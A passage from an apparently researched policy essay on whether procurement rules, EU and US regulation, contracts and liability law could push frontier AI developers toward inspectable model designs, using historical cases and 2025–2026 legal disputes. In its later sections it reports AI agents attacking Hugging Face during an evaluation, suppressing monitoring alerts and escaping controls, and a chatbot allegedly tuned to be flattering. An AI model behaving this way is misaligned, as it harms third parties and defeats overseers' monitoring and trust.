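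Ada is still used in avionics, railway signalling and spacecraft, where its checks help engineers produce the evidence required for certification. SPARK, a restricted version of the language, allows formal verification. This is the best historical example of a niche that keeps a more inspectable way of building things in use for decades while the general market uses other methods. Some of Ada's checks reached ordinary programmers through Java, released in 1995, which also stops a program that reads past the end of a list. But companies adopted Java mainly because the same program could run on different machines, and no government required them to.

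### Three designs that spread

In 1959 each computer maker had, or was planning, its own language for business programs, so a customer who changed machines had to rewrite its programs. The Defense Department had 225 computers and 175 more on order. It brought makers and users together in May, and by the end of the year a committee had designed COBOL, whose statements resemble English ("ADD TAX TO PRICE GIVING TOTAL"). In 1960 the department announced that it would not buy or lease a computer without a COBOL compiler unless the maker could show that COBOL would bring no benefit. That December, engineers ran essentially the same program on computers from two different makers. IBM and Honeywell, which had rival languages, adopted COBOL within a few years. Businesses had the same problem as the department, so they wanted the same solution. The National Research Council notes that business and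 defence both used COBOL widely even though universities never liked it.

The makers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo guidance computer bought integrated circuits, which put several transistors on one piece of silicon, because they needed small, light and reliable electronics. Nobody required integrated circuits, and in the early 1960s they cost more than the separate parts they replaced. According to John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), defence and space took all US production in 1962, when the average circuit cost $50, and 37% in 1968, when it cost $2.33. By then commercial computer makers wanted the circuits too. The armed forces had also financed their own approaches to small electronics, such as the Army's Micro-Module programme, but industry adopted none of them. The government succeeded with integrated circuits by paying for a result it needed and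 leaving the design to private firms.

The light-water reactor uses ordinary water both as a coolant and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The US Navy chose it for submarines partly because it was compact, and the first, *Nautilus*, put to sea under nuclear power in 1955. The power station that opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 used a reactor that the same naval programme had adapted from one designed for an aircraft carrier. Britain and France were then working on gas-cooled reactors, and Canada on reactors cooled by heavy water. Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), argues that light water was probably not the best choice for power stations. But the Navy's early investment gave it a long head start, and by the time rivals were ready for the market, manufacturers and utilities had too much experience with light water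 to switch. Arthur modelled this process, and in this case the first adopter was a military buyer.

### What the successes had in common

| | Orange Book, B2 and above | Ada | COBOL | Integrated circuits | Light-water reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's share of the market | Small | Large at first, then shrinking | Large | All of it at first | No civil market yet |
| Did a rival general design dominate? | Yes | No single one, but C was gaining | No | Yes, separate transistors | No |
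| Cost and delay | Years, and over 100 person-years for one core | Poor compilers for several years | A design within a year | High prices, which the buyer paid | The government paid for early development |
| Exceptions | Agencies bought unrated systems | 31 waivers, and many projects ignored the rule | Only if COBOL brought no benefit | No rule | No rule |
| Use to ordinary customers | Little | Some, but the tools were worse | High | High once prices fell | Mainly the head start |
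| Did the design spread? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every successful attempt began when the government was a large buyer relative to the market and manufacturers were still deciding what to build. These conditions matter more than the absence of a rival technology. Integrated circuits had an established rival, but the missile and space programmes bought enough of them, at high enough prices, for manufacturers to learn to make them cheaply. The Defense Department bought many computers in the 1980s, but its share of the market was too small for companies to redesign their main products around its needs.

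Companies also have to be able to comply before the product becomes outdated. The COBOL committee took months, but the VAX kernel took nine years, and by then the machine it ran on was out of date. A strict rule was neither necessary nor sufficient. Integrated circuits and light-water reactors spread without one, and Ada failed despite having one because officials did not enforce it. COBOL and C2 succeeded because companies could meet their rules quickly, which made it practical for the buyer to refuse products that failed them.

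Ordinary customers must also gain from the design, or at least lose nothing by the time it reaches them. The design need not be the best available. In Cowan's case, light water reactors only had to be further along than their rivals when utilities began to order. An inspectable AI architecture would have to get ahead of end-to-end models, which already have a head start, the customers and most of the engineers. On these points, frontier AI in 2026 looks much more like operating systems in 1983 than integrated circuits in 1962.

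Five cases can't establish such conditions firmly. These five are well known because their outcomes were striking, and a different selection might give a different pattern. The five points of comparison are also related to one another. For example, a government's share tends to be largest when a market is new, before any rival has had time to dominate, so the cases can't show which of the two matters more. All three successes began by the early 1960s, when Washington paid for far more of the country's research than it did later. Some entries in the table also depend on judgement, and counting coal as the rival to nuclear power would change nuclear power's entry in the last column to yes. The cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims, since that takes only one example. Integrated circuits disprove the claim that a specialised buyer can never change a general technology, and Ada disproves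 the claim that a formal requirement always will.

The Orange Book allows a better comparison within a single case. The same government, the same evaluators and many of the same companies were involved at its C2 and B2 levels in the same years, but only C2 reached ordinary products. B2 differed from C2 in that it required companies to restructure their systems and gave commercial customers controls they didn't want. SELinux helps a little to separate the effects of these two differences. Mandatory access control spread to billions of phones once it had a use there and could be added to an existing system, but the verified kernel still did not spread.

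## What regulated and government buyers ask of model suppliers today

In the 1980s the armed forces could make demands directly of the companies that designed computers. Today a bank or hospital often uses a frontier model through software bought from another company, so a demand for evidence has to pass through two contracts to reach the model's developer. European law requires some cooperation along that chain, and the US government writes conditions into its own purchases. Neither appears to have changed the architecture of a model sold on the general market.

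### From a lender to the model's developer

Suppose a software company sells European banks a system that scores loan applicants, built on a frontier model that it accesses over the internet. The EU AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use and places most of the duties on the software company, as the system's "provider". The company must manage risks, control data quality, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system suitably accurate. The bank, as "deployer", must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the results.

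The software company can't do all of this alone. If its tests show that the system misjudges applicants with Portuguese payslips, it may need to know how much Portuguese the model saw in training, and only the developer can tell it. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the two companies to set out in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the software company needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, notes that the rule covers suppliers of components, "including models". It also warns that real supply chains are "far more complex and dynamic" than the roles in the Act. The preamble to the rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, also mentions suppliers of retraining, testing and evaluation.

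The article doesn't list what the agreement must contain, and it protects trade secrets. A developer with thousands of customers can therefore offer all of them the same standard terms, and a small software company has little power to negotiate better ones.

If the bank instead starts scoring applicants with a general chatbot, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the same article (current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*). The chatbot's maker must then normally cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use is enough to do this. This is a mild version of the relocation objection, since the developer prohibits a use without changing the product.

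Article 53 puts a duty on model developers whether or not any customer asks. Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own obligations. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the acceptable use policy
- its architecture and number of parameters
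- the form and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the training data

The word "architecture" does appear, but only as something to describe, as in FDA's proposed master file.

Article 13 is the provision closest to a design rule. It requires companies to design the high-risk system as a whole to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". On a strict reading, a loan officer would have to be able to see what produced a score. A frontier model that assigned the score directly would probably fail, but a system with a scorecard placed behind the language model could comply. On a loose reading, clear instructions, known error rates and a list of the main factors would be enough. The standards for compliance aren't finished, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law, so much of the Act's effect on architecture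 depends on what the standards committee writes.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, and Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) puts its entry into force at 27 July, six days before the deadline. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies |
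|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, including Article 53 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay is meant to give the standards committee time to finish. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives December 2026 as the date for existing systems.

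The high-risk duties that should make software companies press their suppliers have not begun, so the absence of visible pressure in 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks. A grace period may delay that pressure further. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes how the Omnibus clarified the treatment of systems that are on the market before the new dates. In general, the high-risk duties apply to those systems only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender's supplier that launches a system in November 2027 therefore has a reason to keep its design, even if a more readable one becomes available the following year.

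The marking rule applies directly to the makers of general-purpose systems and changes their products' output. One way to mark text is to use a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at each word and nudge the model to favour one half. In 200 words of human writing, about 100 would come from the favoured halves by chance, give or take seven. If the nudge raises the count to 140, anyone with the key can tell that a machine wrote the text. The system applies the nudge when it picks each word from the network's scores, so the developer doesn't have to retrain or redesign the network.

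### What customers obtain by contract

Most of what regulated customers get from model suppliers comes from ordinary commercial terms, and four of these are common.

The first request is for a fixed version of the model. Developers sell dated versions and keep each one's weights unchanged until they retire it, so a bank that has validated a version can rely on that validation for a while. But old versions take up chips that could serve newer ones, so no supplier keeps them forever. If validation takes a bank four months and the supplier retires each version a year after release, the bank gets at most eight months of use from each validation.

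Suppliers also give customers notice before retiring a version or changing a feature. Anthropic, for instance, has promised at least 60 days' notice for its public models. A bank that needs four months to validate the replacement would have to start about two months before a 60-day notice arrived.

Audit logs record who sent what to the model, when, and what it returned. They let a bank reconstruct a disputed case and rerun the same input, but they don't record why the model answered as it did.

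Private deployment usually means the model runs inside the customer's own section of a cloud service, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, in a chosen country. The supplier commonly agrees not to train on what the customer sends. This leaves the developer with less data for training the general model, but it doesn't make the model easier to inspect.

A developer can add all four to a finished end-to-end model and so win a larger share of regulated business without redesigning the model. US bank supervisors do not insist on more either.

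There appears to be no public case of a bank, hospital or manufacturer getting a frontier developer to change a model's architecture, or the training of the version sold to everyone. Contracts are confidential, so a small change for a large customer could have gone unnoticed. A change of architecture would be harder to hide, because developers describe new models at length and an interpretable architecture would be a selling point.

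The nearest case is Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that Anthropic announced in June 2025. Anthropic said it had built them from the agencies' feedback, and that they refused less often when asked to work with classified material. So a customer did change how a developer trained a frontier model, but the change was only in behaviour, and only in a version that other customers couldn't buy. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, Anthropic chose two products, and adapting one model was far cheaper than designing a second.

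### Federal purchasing rules

The US government has more leverage than any bank because it buys for hundreds of agencies, writes its own terms, and can exclude a supplier from all of them at once. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets those terms through memoranda that bind the agencies.

OMB issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025) covers how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits, agencies must test a system before they deploy it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. These duties fall on the agency and resemble those of a European deployer. The companion memorandum, on buying AI, tells agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor and bars vendors from training public models on non-public government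 data without explicit consent. Both were meant to speed up adoption. In the White House (2025) announcement, the federal chief information officer blamed the government's slow uptake largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

The third memorandum is more specific about what a model should be like. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, carries out an executive order against "woke AI" that President Trump signed in July. Language models that agencies buy must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

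That last rule covers how developers train models, so it could in principle have changed the product for everyone. But OMB asks for much more modest evidence. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency that wants more may ask about training steps, system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

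One suggested test uses pairs of opposing prompts. For example, a tester asks for the best case for a higher minimum wage, then the best case against it, and compares the quality and length of the answers. If the model refuses 2 of 100 requests on one side and 15 of 100 on the other, the vendor needs to fix the imbalance. The method works on any model, whether or not people can interpret its internal workings.

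Agencies must make the important requirements "material" to the contract, so that they can end it if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get weak scrutiny. Agencies need to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable". Many agencies buy through resellers, and OMB concedes that what they can then learn or get changed depends on whether the developer will cooperate. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, open-source models and a contractor's incidental use of AI are exempt. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Ada mandate had firmer terms, and many projects ignored it.

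The executive order may have made the models sold to everyone more neutral, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much. OpenAI published a measure of political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic published a test with paired prompts in November. Both came after the order and before the memorandum, so the order might explain some of the publishing, and perhaps some of the training. However, Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before the order, and developers have commercial reasons to avoid annoying users on either side of politics. Any effect was on the answers of end-to-end models, and the buyer judged the models by those answers.

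OMB also lets agencies ask vendors whether they modified a model to comply with another government's regulations. Published answers would help settle how far European rules affect models sold outside Europe, but the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish them.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The memorandum exempts national security systems, so the largest dispute between a government buyer and a frontier developer arose under other rules. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei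 on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, "even if unrelated to the military".

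The last measure matters most for leverage. Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, about 0.3% of a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate, which a developer can afford to lose. But many of Anthropic's largest customers also sell to the department, so a ban on dealing with them would have threatened its general revenue. A niche buyer can't normally threaten a supplier's general revenue. In March the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) found that these "broad punitive measures were likely unlawful" and suspended them, and in August it ruled for Anthropic.

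The department had also excluded Claude from its own systems under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and that exclusion has survived so far. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it during the case. The court called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

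The majority's reasoning is directly relevant to inspectability. The department feared that Claude might stop working when it was needed. It cited Anthropic's power to alter the model's guardrails and weights, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote kill switch. The court replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber".

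A fixed version in private deployment, which satisfies many banks, would have resolved the worry about remote changes. It would not have resolved the worry about the next version, because the buyer could not read what the new training had put into the model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the judges at the May hearing suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be justification enough. An inspectable design could have helped, since the department could have checked each version for a rule that made it refuse military work. Such distrust might lead a buyer to demand an inspectable design.

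The department instead asked for a contract term allowing all lawful uses, and when Anthropic refused, it turned to other suppliers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that in May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks. Any of those companies might also train a model that refuses some order, and a promise to allow all lawful uses doesn't let the department see whether it has.

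Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, so the dispute didn't change Claude's terms, and there is no public evidence that it changed how Anthropic trains Claude for anyone else. The dispute may have influenced other developers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". A developer that took this warning seriously might train its models to refuse less, but it wouldn't gain a reason to choose readable models over opaque ones.

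The case isn't over. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported the company's request in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

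### The White House accord

Government purchasing rules affect a developer only through what it sells to the government. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers frontier models regardless of who buys them. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this.

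The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

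A supplier can meet all of these requirements without an inspectable design. For example, a company could adopt a control that requires it to run 500 tests for deception before each release and delay the model if it fails more than five. The auditor would check that staff ran the tests, counted the failures honestly and delayed the release when required. The auditor could give a good report without forming any view of the model's goals, even if the model were entirely opaque. Of the four meanings of "verifiable", this one is a documented process with test results on file.

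The accord does include something close to one of Russell's red lines, that companies should ensure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models did so. The accord calls for controls rather than the proof Russell wants, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had some controls when their models got out.

The accord also carries no penalty. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

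The roadmaps due on 31 December could still cover model design, since "technical safety controls" is broad enough to include tools that read a model's internal activity or a commitment to keep its written reasoning legible. Each company decides what its roadmap includes, and the January standards will be internal.

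## Whether liability reaches the model developer

Banks and hospitals can seldom force better terms on a frontier developer, and the White House accord carries no penalty. But an injured person can sue without anyone's agreement. Damages come out of the developer's general revenue, so a serious threat of them might change a general-purpose model even though requests from a niche have not. Under ordinary US law, most claims over a tool built on a frontier model would probably reach only the hospital or the company that sold the tool. A new European law makes it easier to bring claims against the model developer, and several US states have sued OpenAI directly.

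### One wrong dose

Suppose a software company sells hospitals a tool that reads patients' notes and suggests drug doses, using a frontier model that it accesses over the internet. A patient needs gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing at high doses, and the hospital gives 5 milligrams per kilogram. The notes say "132 lb (60 kg)", but the model misreads the weight as 132 kg, so the tool suggests 660 mg instead of 300. The doctor approves the dose, and the patient loses some hearing.

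The doctor is the easiest person to sue. The patient would normally have to show that a competent doctor would have caught the mistake, which shouldn't be hard when the patient plainly doesn't weigh 132 kilograms. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it may be at fault itself if it expected doctors to approve each dose in ten seconds. If the hospital or its insurer pays in full, the patient has no further claim, and the matter ends unless the hospital tries to recover the money from its supplier.

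In the United States, the company that made the tool is partly protected from liability. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the seller of a medical product generally meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, so a manual that tells doctors to verify the weight would generally be enough. The patient could still argue that the design was defective because the tool never compared the two weights in the notes. FDA clearance through the 510(k) route usually doesn't block that claim, but the fuller approval required for the riskiest devices often does.

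The model developer is better protected. Its contract with the tool maker will typically disclaim accuracy, make the tool maker responsible for checking outputs, and cap what the developer owes, often at a year's fees. Under such a cap, a tool maker that pays the patient $2 million can recover at most $150,000 if that was its fee for the year. The patient never signed that contract, so the cap doesn't apply if the patient sues the developer directly. But a US claimant who sues the supplier of a component generally has to show that the component itself was defective, or that the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. A developer with thousands of customers will reply that the model reads most notes correctly and that the tool maker chose to use its answer without checking it.

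That defence can fail. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI and against Google, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component and helped integrate it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury has considered the theory.

### What the European directive changes

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 that made manufacturers liable for harm from defective goods even if they had been careful. The directive extends this liability to software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its preamble treats AI providers as manufacturers.

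The patient could therefore sue the tool maker for the whole tool, including any defective component. If the model was defective and made the tool defective, the developer would be liable too, and the patient could collect the full sum from either company. No contract can limit that right. The doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce what the companies owe the patient, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative there.

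The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. If a company doesn't comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product lacks the logging that safety law requires. This second presumption will matter more for medical AI once the AI Act's duties begin in August 2028.

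Another presumption requires the court to presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The patient might be able to show that the notes gave the right weight and that the tool suggested 660 mg, but not whether the error came from the model, the tool maker's instructions to it, or the code that fetched the notes. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity and says that claimants need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that they face this difficulty. The companies can then try to rebut the presumption. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the tool's design, for instance because the tool maker instructed the model to return only the first number it found.

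The directive covers death and injury, damage to property not used only for work, and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so an applicant whom a bank's model wrongly refuses can't use it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, but not for money it loses, and JPMorgan leaves its agent's losses with the client. The directive therefore adds little pressure from banking, the sector whose rules come closest to requiring a readable model.

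Information also falls outside the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong answer is information too. The argument is weaker for the dose tool, because the harm comes from software that calculates a number for doctors to use.

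Which company pays in the end depends partly on who has money. Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from some business policies. If the patient's damages are €800,000 and an uninsured tool maker can pay only €200,000, the patient can collect the other €600,000 from the developer if the developer is also liable. A tool maker that pays the whole sum can seek a share back from the developer under national law. The directive expressly lets small software suppliers exclude such claims by contract. Frontier developers aren't small, so national courts may have to decide whether their liability caps are enforceable.

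### Where the directive is in force

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve states had drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

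If a state misses the deadline, patients there generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Normally a manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but the directive lets states refuse this defence. Finland will continue to refuse it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

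The directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. (Reed Smith notes that a correction moved this date back by one day.) Older products stay under the old rules unless their makers change them substantially, and the preamble says a software update can count as a substantial change. A tool maker that switches to a new model because its supplier has retired the old one may therefore bring an old tool under the new law.

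A companion proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring fault-based claims under national law. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the fault caused the harm. A loan applicant who suffered discrimination might have used it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new law. But *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree about reviving such rules.

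### Which design the rules reward

A developer's expected payments are the number of harms, times the share that lead to a successful claim, times the average award. An inspectable design might reduce the number of harms but give claimants better evidence. The table uses invented figures of 10 harms a year from an end-to-end model, 8 from an inspectable one, and an average award of €500,000.

| Rule | End-to-end model | Inspectable model |
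|---|---|---|
| Claimant must prove the defect | 30% succeed, €1.5 million | 60% succeed, €2.4 million |
| Court presumes a defect in complex cases | 70% succeed, €3.5 million | 60% succeed, €2.4 million |
| Same presumption, but both developers keep good logs and test records | 40% succeed, €2.0 million | 50% succeed, €2.0 million |

With no presumption, the opaque model costs its developer less although it hurts more people. Under the European presumption it costs its developer more, which is the best argument that the directive favours inspectable designs. The advantage of those designs depends on how easily a developer can rebut the presumption by other means, and in the gentamicin case this seems feasible. If the tool maker saved the notes and the developer kept that version of the model, an expert could run the same input 1,000 times. If the model returned 132 kilograms in forty of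 those runs, it would be a likely source of the error, and if it never did, the fault would probably lie elsewhere. This test requires only the fixed versions and audit logs that regulated customers already obtain by contract.

An inspectable model's records could give a faster and more certain answer. They might show that the concept "pounds" was barely active when the model wrote 132, which would help the patient and the tool maker against the developer, or that the model had read the units correctly, which would help the developer. A developer can know that a court may order it to hand over these records, but not which side they will help.

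General test results are of limited help to a developer under strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. An error rate of one in 10,000 shows that the developer took care, but a patient harmed by the one bad answer may still argue that a safe product would have caught it. Test records help mainly when they are evidence that something else caused the harm.

Neither European nor US law makes it easy for a claimant to argue that the model developer should have used a different architecture. Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. In a design case, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. They would be unlikely to find a network that needs 8 times the computing power reasonable. They would readily accept a few lines of code that convert pounds to kilograms and stop when the two weights disagree,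 but the tool maker left those out. So the most predictable effect of these rules is more spending on the assurance layer.

### The suits against OpenAI

None of the states' claims against OpenAI depends on a hospital or bank. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint includes negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices. On 14 October Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. Their main allegation, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), is that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and gave it simulated compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. The states also say that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous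 medical advice and sometimes encouraged self-harm, and that OpenAI misled the public about the chatbot's safety. OpenAI says it has age-specific protections and will keep working on safeguards.

Besides money, the states want courts to order changes in how ChatGPT works. An order to make it less agreeable would probably require OpenAI to retrain a model that it sells to everyone, so the law could change general-purpose products this way. But OpenAI could comply by changing the model's behavior, without making the network any easier to interpret.

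Some of the states also ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. This comes close to Russell's demand that developers carry the burden of proof. If a court required a proof, no current end-to-end model could satisfy the order. If it accepted good test results, OpenAI could keep its present designs. Courts usually prefer remedies they can supervise, which makes them more likely to accept test results.

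California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a product that the company had not yet released. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

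The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts them at $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. If a court instead counted a million misled users, they would total $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations. State suits can lead to payments this large. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

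California based much of its case on what OpenAI had written about itself. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state also accuses the company of publicly disclosing only 27 of the incidents. A developer could conclude that it should look harder for problems and report them all, or that it should write less down. The measures OpenAI has announced since July, such as more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, are all controls outside the model itself.

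### Aguirre's proposal

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would make liability depend on the kind of system a developer builds. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for the harm even if they had taken every precaution, and each responsible company could owe the full amount. Ordinary liability would apply to systems that are weak, narrow or passive, or that their developers can guarantee to be safe and controllable. *Keep the Future Human* also proposes tracking computing power, capping it by law, and setting safety standards that rise with risk.

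Strict liability would remove the odd incentive in the table. If all harms led to payment, the end-to-end model would cost €5 million a year and the inspectable one €4 million, however good the claimant's evidence. The exemption for controllable systems would add to that advantage, so a developer would accept a larger performance penalty for an inspectable design.

Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities for which US law already makes people pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Critics object that this rule would burden useful products. The maker of a dose tool that prevented 50 errors a year and caused 8 would pay for the 8 and receive no credit for the 50. Supporters can answer that hospitals would pay more for a tool that prevents errors, just as customers still hire blasting companies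 whose prices include the cost of accidents. That answer works for the dose tool, whose benefits go mostly to the hospital and its patients, but less well for research tools, whose benefits spread to people who never pay for them.

A harder objection is that no company could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of damages stops growing once they exceed what the company owns. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, proposes letting people sue over disasters that nearly became catastrophic and adding punitive damages for the larger risk. If an AI system caused $10 million of harm, and the same conduct had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, the court would add $100 million to the award, the expected cost of the larger disaster. But a jury that put the chance at one in a million would add only $1 million, and people's estimates of AI risk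 differ by far more than this factor of 100. Aguirre relies less on courts to estimate such chances, because the caps on computing power would apply before any harm occurred.

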